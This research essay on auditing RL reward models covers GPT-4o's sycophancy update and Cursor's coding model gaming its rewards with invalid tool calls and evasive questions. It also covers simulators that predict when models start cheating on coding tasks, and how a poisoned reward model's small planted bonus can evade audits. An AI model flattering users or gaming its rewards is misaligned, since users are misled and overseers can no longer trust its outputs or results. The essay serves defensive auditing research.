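A reward that looks acceptable alone can cause problems when combined with other changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

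Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update.

Optimizing against the thumbs reward alone would probably have produced agreeable answers, since users' ratings sometimes favour them. But the company could not have learned from this how agreeable the answers would remain once the other rewards were added. To find out, the auditor has to optimize against the whole mixture at the intended weights, then repeat the run without the new reward.

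Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found faults that depended on more than the scores. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding model on rewards drawn from users' behaviour and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The training system discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because discarded examples never earned a negative reward, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

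A best-of-n audit of the scoring function would miss that exploit if the discarding happened elsewhere in the training code. The response wouldn't need a high score to be reinforced, since no score was better than a bad one. A short RL run could reveal the exploit, but only if it handled data the same way as the real training.

The model also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the edit rate was falling, and they changed the reward. They chart the edit rate over time but publish no rate for the broken tool calls, so it is hard to judge how long a trial run would have needed to reveal them.

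### Using small runs to predict larger ones

The best-documented trial runs concern coding rewards. Deng and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, asked whether runs on a small model could predict when a larger one would start cheating on programming tasks. They recorded 325 runs, using about 9,000 GPU-hours, and fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the chances that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else, and it learns how each batch of attempts changes those chances.

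The researchers then tested the method on eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. It needed sample responses from each starting policy but no training on that policy. It predicted the typical step at which at least half of the attempts would be cheats with an error of 11.3%. An estimate based on five real runs of the same setup was off by 23.5%, because runs with identical settings vary so much.

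Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the training prompts. Real runs with that order trained for 96.6% longer before cheating took over. Moving from easy prompts to hard ones made cheating worse, as did sampling more attempts per prompt.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the general problem of measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. OpenAI had to work this out for goblins after the fact. Such measurements could help a developer compare several rewards in one run, but the developer must first decide which trait to measure. The simulator has the same limitation, because it was trained on runs in which a detector had already labelled every cheat.

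## What an audit costs and what it misses

A developer with a dozen minor rewards like the one behind OpenAI's goblins will probably audit all of them only if each audit takes few resources.

### A budget for one audit

The estimate below assumes a policy and a reward model with 4 billion parameters each, responses of 512 tokens, and H100 GPUs. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured peak of 1,583 generated tokens per second per GPU for a model of this size. That model paused to run commands during long computer tasks, so generation should be faster for short answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, for a 70-billion-parameter model, scoring a batch of responses takes about a sixth as long as writing it. *OPPO* (2025) has a similar split, with one GPU in eight running a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

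Training also has to update the weights. In Wei and colleagues' runs with GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt, generation took about 80% of the GPU time.

| Part of the audit | Volume | Tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 on 1,000 prompts | 32,000 responses | 16 million | 3.4 |
| RL run: 100 steps, 512 prompts, 8 responses each | 409,600 responses | 210 million | 52 |
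| Every one-token answer to one prompt | 256,000 scorings | 8 million | 0.2 |

The total is about 56 H100-hours, or $170 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

Reported GPU times are of the same order as the estimates above. Kwa and colleagues spent about 5 hours on one H100 on their samples and plots. Under the assumptions above, that work would take about two hours, but one of their reward models was nearly twice the assumed size. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, puts a full run with a 4-billion-parameter model at about 28 hours on one H100, for a task with checkable answers, and advises adding 20–30% for failed runs. One of Wei and colleagues' runs took 342 GPU-hours with only a quarter as many responses as the run in the table, because each response was about 15,000 tokens long.

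Searching for longer strings takes more time than trying single tokens. Kwa and colleagues' search over 133-token strings took 8 hours. Repeating it from ten starting strings would take 80 hours, longer than the RL run.

Auditing takes much more compute with larger models. At the guide's timings for a 70-billion-parameter model, best-of-32 would take 160 to 240 GPU-hours and the RL run 2,800 to 4,300. These are probably overestimates, since the timings come from batches of only 128 responses spread over 64 GPUs. But Meta's full training runs with the heart reward took roughly 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours each, so a "short" RL run could use a large fraction of the compute of a full one, while best-of-32 would still use a few percent.

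Language-model judges add little to the cost of an audit. An auditor who runs paired tests on 20 suspicions, with 100 prompts and three rewriting models for each, needs 6,000 rewrites and 6,000 judgments, or about 12 million tokens. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that having AI agents read training records cost $1.56 for 1.3 million tokens with Claude Opus and about 5 cents for 1.7 million with Qwen3.5-plus. At those rates, the paired tests would cost between 33 cents and $15. Agents reread a lot of text, and providers often discount repeated text, so calls on new text could cost several times more.

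The largest cost of an audit is paying people to read responses. The 1,000 top-scoring responses contain about 380,000 words, which would take one person 27 hours to read. At $50 an hour, that costs eight times as much as the GPUs. Most auditors will read a sample and check the rest with phrase counts and language models, which is partly why an audit can miss a planted preference in the ways described below.

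### Ordinary biases hide the planted one

An auditor who finds that the top-scoring responses are long and full of bullet points has found a real pattern, but may stop there and miss another problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* reports a similar case. In its test environment, CHERRL, a language-model judge scores responses, and any response with a chosen feature gets a fixed bonus. In one run the feature was a blessing phrase, a kind of warm closing. Six AI agents examined the training record without knowing about the bonus. All six noticed that something was wrong, but only two described the closings. The others blamed padding, length or formatting.

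One countermeasure is to subtract the known biases. The auditor predicts each response's excess score from its length, number of headers and other familiar features, then ranks the responses by what is left over. If those features explain half the variance in these scores, a bonus of 1 standard deviation becomes 1.4 standard deviations of the remainder. In a batch of 32, a response with the bonus would then rank first about 28% of the time instead of 17%, and the auditor would need half as many responses to detect the bonus by averaging.

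The subtraction can also remove part of what the auditor is looking for. If an attacker's planted replies were all long, the fit would count some of the brand's bonus as an effect of length, and that part would be subtracted. The subtraction also corrects only for biases that somebody has already identified.

The auditor could also repair the ordinary biases in a copy of the reward model and audit the copy. He et al. found six likely biases in one reward model from explanations of 50 response pairs. When they fine-tuned three reward models against biases found this way, all three improved on two tests of bias and mostly kept their general accuracy. But fine-tuning may also weaken the planted preference, or move a bias to another feature, as Lamparth et al. warned. The auditor should therefore use the copy to search for problems and confirm any findings on the original.

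Changing the prompts can also help. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for hidden training in a language model by finding tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. One test model was trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in recipes, and then trained further to conceal them. Changing the set of reference texts changed which beliefs appeared at the top of the token list. An auditor could likewise list the top-scoring responses for each topic separately, so that a strong bias in one topic doesn't hide a weaker preference in another.

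### A bonus that decides only close comparisons

An attacker can keep the bonus small. If scores for the same prompt are normally distributed, a bonus of b standard deviations changes the order of two randomly chosen responses with probability

Φ( b/√2 ) − ½

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For b = 0.1 this is under 3%, so the reward model's accuracy on test pairs would hardly change.

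In theory, such a bonus is easy to produce deliberately. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the brand's reply wins a fraction w of otherwise equal pairs, the reward model learns a bonus of log(w/(1 − w)). Winning 90% of them gives 2.2 points, and winning 55% gives only 0.2. Real reward models may not follow this formula as closely. *Alignment Tampering* reports that when biased pairs were mixed into ordinary preference data, best-of-n sampling amplified the bias about as much with 5% of such pairs as with a fully biased dataset, but did not amplify it at 3%.

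Detecting a small bonus takes many samples. If the bonus is 0.1 standard deviations, the auditor needs about 2,260 responses that mention the brand for an even chance of passing the corrected threshold from the earlier section on phrase counts. If one response in 1,000 mentions the brand, the auditor needs 2.3 million samples, which take about 240 H100-hours.

A smaller bonus is harder to detect, but it has less effect. Halving the bonus makes the auditor draw four times as many samples, but it also reduces the multiplier exp(b/β) to its square root. In the earlier example, where the bonus was ten times β, the multiplier on the odds of a mention would fall from about 22,000 to about 150.

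That protection depends on the KL penalty, which some developers no longer use. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained their language models without it. When β is zero, nothing limits the eventual effect of a small bonus, and making the bonus smaller only delays exploitation. The CHERRL runs fit this. When certain words in health answers earned a bonus, exploitation began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5, and step 133 with 0.3. A 100-step trial would have ended before the smallest bonus had a clear effect, but a full run would have shown it.

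The best countermeasure is a paired test on a list of names, because most of the variation between responses cancels within a pair. If the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 100 pairs measure the bonus to within about 0.03, which is enough to detect a bonus of 0.1. But rewriting responses to make the pairs has side effects of a similar size, judging by how much results differed across the three rewriting models Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used. Swapping one company's name for another's in a fixed sentence avoids most of these side effects, but it understates the bonus when the rival's name also gets part of it, as happened with Pepsi and BP.

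### A slant that no phrase betrays

A reward model could favour subtly bad reasoning, and then there may be no phrase to count. Suppose that W is a weak judge's opinion of a mathematical solution, S is a stronger judge's opinion, and the reward model's score is

(1 − ε) · W − ε · S

When ε is small, the reward model mostly agrees with the weak judge but scores the worse of two solutions higher when the weak judge can hardly tell them apart. Suppose the two judges' scores, W for the weak judge and S for the stronger one, are normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5. Raising ε from 0 to 0.2 then reduces the improvement from best-of-n sampling by 3% in W and 45% in S. At ε = ⅓, 87% of the improvement in W remains, but S doesn't improve. For small ε, the loss in W grows with the square of ε and the loss in S grows in proportion to ε, so much of the improvement in S can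 be lost before the weak judge detects a problem.

A small best-of-n experiment on mathematics problems showed the same pattern. The weak judge was a classifier built on a weak model, and the stronger judge came from a model specialized in mathematics. The share of correct answers had fallen a long way before the weak classifier's average score dropped. The experiment did not include policy training, so it is unclear how large ε could become before training made the fault obvious.

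On problems with known answers, the auditor can check whether the highest-scoring of n samples is correct more often than an ordinary sample as n rises. A fall in accuracy would reveal a fault, but it wouldn't prove tampering, because overoptimization can produce the same fall in a weak reward model that no one tampered with. The auditor can't run this check on advice or political questions, because they have no answer key.

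Optimization can amplify political slants. *Alignment Tampering* trained policies whose better responses also carried a bias, then trained reward models on rankings of those responses. Three of the nine biases it tested involved brand names, and the other six included sexism, populism, militarism and a wish for self-preservation. Best-of-n sampling with up to 16 responses amplified all nine. A text search could find the brand names, but detecting the other six required a language model to look for the particular bias. An auditor can do the same with a list of slants, though the list may be incomplete and the language model may share a slant it is supposed to detect.

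They also tried a test that doesn't require naming the bias. It samples 512 responses to a prompt, converts each to a list of numbers with a language model, and checks whether the high-scoring and low-scoring responses form separate clusters. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for a biased policy and two for an ordinary one. It was poor at detecting individual prompts, with a false-positive rate of 56%. The sampling alone would take about 11 H100-hours on the budget above, which is practical, but I expect the test to do worse on a bias that varies by degree, since it relies on two distinct kinds of response.

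### When the audit differs from the training

An audit can also miss a planted preference because it uses the wrong policy. In *Alignment Tampering*, a policy whose better answers tended to mention "AI" went from using the word in 19% of responses to nearly 100% under reinforcement learning. Two clean policies, of the kind an outside auditor might substitute, changed much less when trained with reward models that had learned from the same biased preference data. At their best checkpoints, use of the word had risen from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

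Models also differ in how much a learned preference affects what they write. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used to train two models directly, without a reward model. The attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts for the Pythia model and 7% for the Qwen model.

An audit can match training more closely by using the developer's own policy, training prompts, system prompts and length limits, but outside auditors may not have access to them. Even a developer can't match everything in advance, because the policy changes during training and may start writing content it never wrote at the start. Repeating best-of-32 with the current policy every few hundred steps would catch some of this, and each repeat would take 3.4 H100-hours.

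Some developers also replace the reward model during training. *Alignment Tampering* includes five rounds in which the researchers collected new preferences, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again from the start. The bias grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and very little in the fifth. An audit of the first reward model would have been a poor guide to the last one, so each new version needs its own audit.

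### Attackers who know about the audit

No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to study an attacker who adapts to an optimization audit of a reward model. Recent research on attacks has focused on other problems. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attackers who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset, and Dutta and colleagues wanted triggers that work in unfamiliar wording.

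The closest case is in image classifiers. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers a provider who knows exactly how an inspector will test its model. The provider trains a clean model, then trains a poisoned one to imitate its outputs. Someone who controlled a reward model's training could similarly make it match a clean model on ordinary responses while keeping the bonus for rare ones. The paper also notes that a provider who suspects an inspection can supply a clean model instead. A developer who buys a reward model can prevent that swap by auditing the exact weights it will use in training.

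*SpecGuard* (2026) gives some reason to think that hiding an attack makes it less effective. It detects triggered prompts in language models that use a small model to draft tokens for a larger one, because the larger model rejects more drafts when a trigger is present. Training the poisoned model to suppress this signal made the attack much less successful. With milder suppression, the attack remained fully effective, but detection still worked fairly well, with an AUC of 0.92. The small-bonus calculation above has the same trade-off, but nobody has tested it against a real audit.

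### Planting preferences to measure an audit

A developer can find out what an audit would miss by planting preferences in copies of the reward model and auditing those copies. The simplest way to plant a preference is to add a bonus to the reward model's output whenever a response contains the chosen content, as CHERRL does with its judge. For best-of-n sampling, this needs no new GPU time, because the developer can reuse the stored responses and scores, add a bonus for a name that already appears at a known rate, and pick the winners again. Whoever plants the preferences should keep them secret from the auditor and include some unmodified copies to measure false alarms.

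The table gives the expected results for the best-of-32 budget if the auditor averages the excess scores of all responses containing each phrase. It uses the one-in-a-million threshold and normally distributed scores.

| Base rate | Bonus of 0.25 SD | 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | under 1% | 3% | 78% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 18% |

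An auditor who tests only a list of 500 names can use a looser threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, this raises the chance of detecting a bonus of half a standard deviation from 3% to about 19%, and the chance of detecting a bonus of a full standard deviation from 78% to about 95%. Detection rates in an actual sensitivity test would probably be lower, because real scores are messier and auditors overlook things.

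The CHERRL experiments come closest to a published sensitivity test for RL runs. The policy had 4 billion parameters, and the main runs all used a bonus of 0.5.

| Planted preference | Task | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | Step 68 |
| Certain words | Health | Step 91 |
| Certain words | Instruction following | Step 116 |
| A set format | Instruction following | Step 301 |
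| Self-praise | Health | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | Step 478 |
| A set format | Health | Never |
| Blessing phrases | Instruction following | Never |

A 100-step run would have reached the start of exploitation in two of the eight cases. The order in which features took off was partly predictable from the first 60 steps. During those steps, self-praise was more common in bad answers than in good ones, so ordinary improvement worked against it, while the features that took off early were about as common in good answers as in bad. Planted content that fits naturally into good answers should therefore appear sooner. An auditor who counts phrases might also see a rise before the recorded start of exploitation, because by then the feature was already common among high scorers and the rewards had visibly diverged.

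Sensitivity tests with RL runs take a lot of compute. Testing twelve combinations of bonus and base rate, with three runs each, would take about 1,900 H100-hours on the budget above. The CHERRL experiments took about 2,000.

A preference planted by adding a bonus to the reward model's score is simpler than one from a real attack, which may depend on tone or spread to similar names. A developer should therefore train at least a few copies of the reward model on poisoned preference pairs. The number of trials limits what the developer can conclude. If the auditor finds all 30 planted preferences of some kind, the developer can be 95% confident that the audit detects at least 90% of preferences of that kind.

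A clean result lets an auditor say, for example, that the audit found no preference for a company name and that, with this policy and these prompts, it would probably have found an untriggered one if the name appeared in at least 0.1% of responses and earned at least one standard deviation of reward. The reassurance this gives depends on the detection rate. If 1% of reward models had a planted preference, a clean result from an audit that catches 80% of them would lower the chance that the model has one to 0.2%. With a detection rate of 3%, the chance would still be 0.97%.
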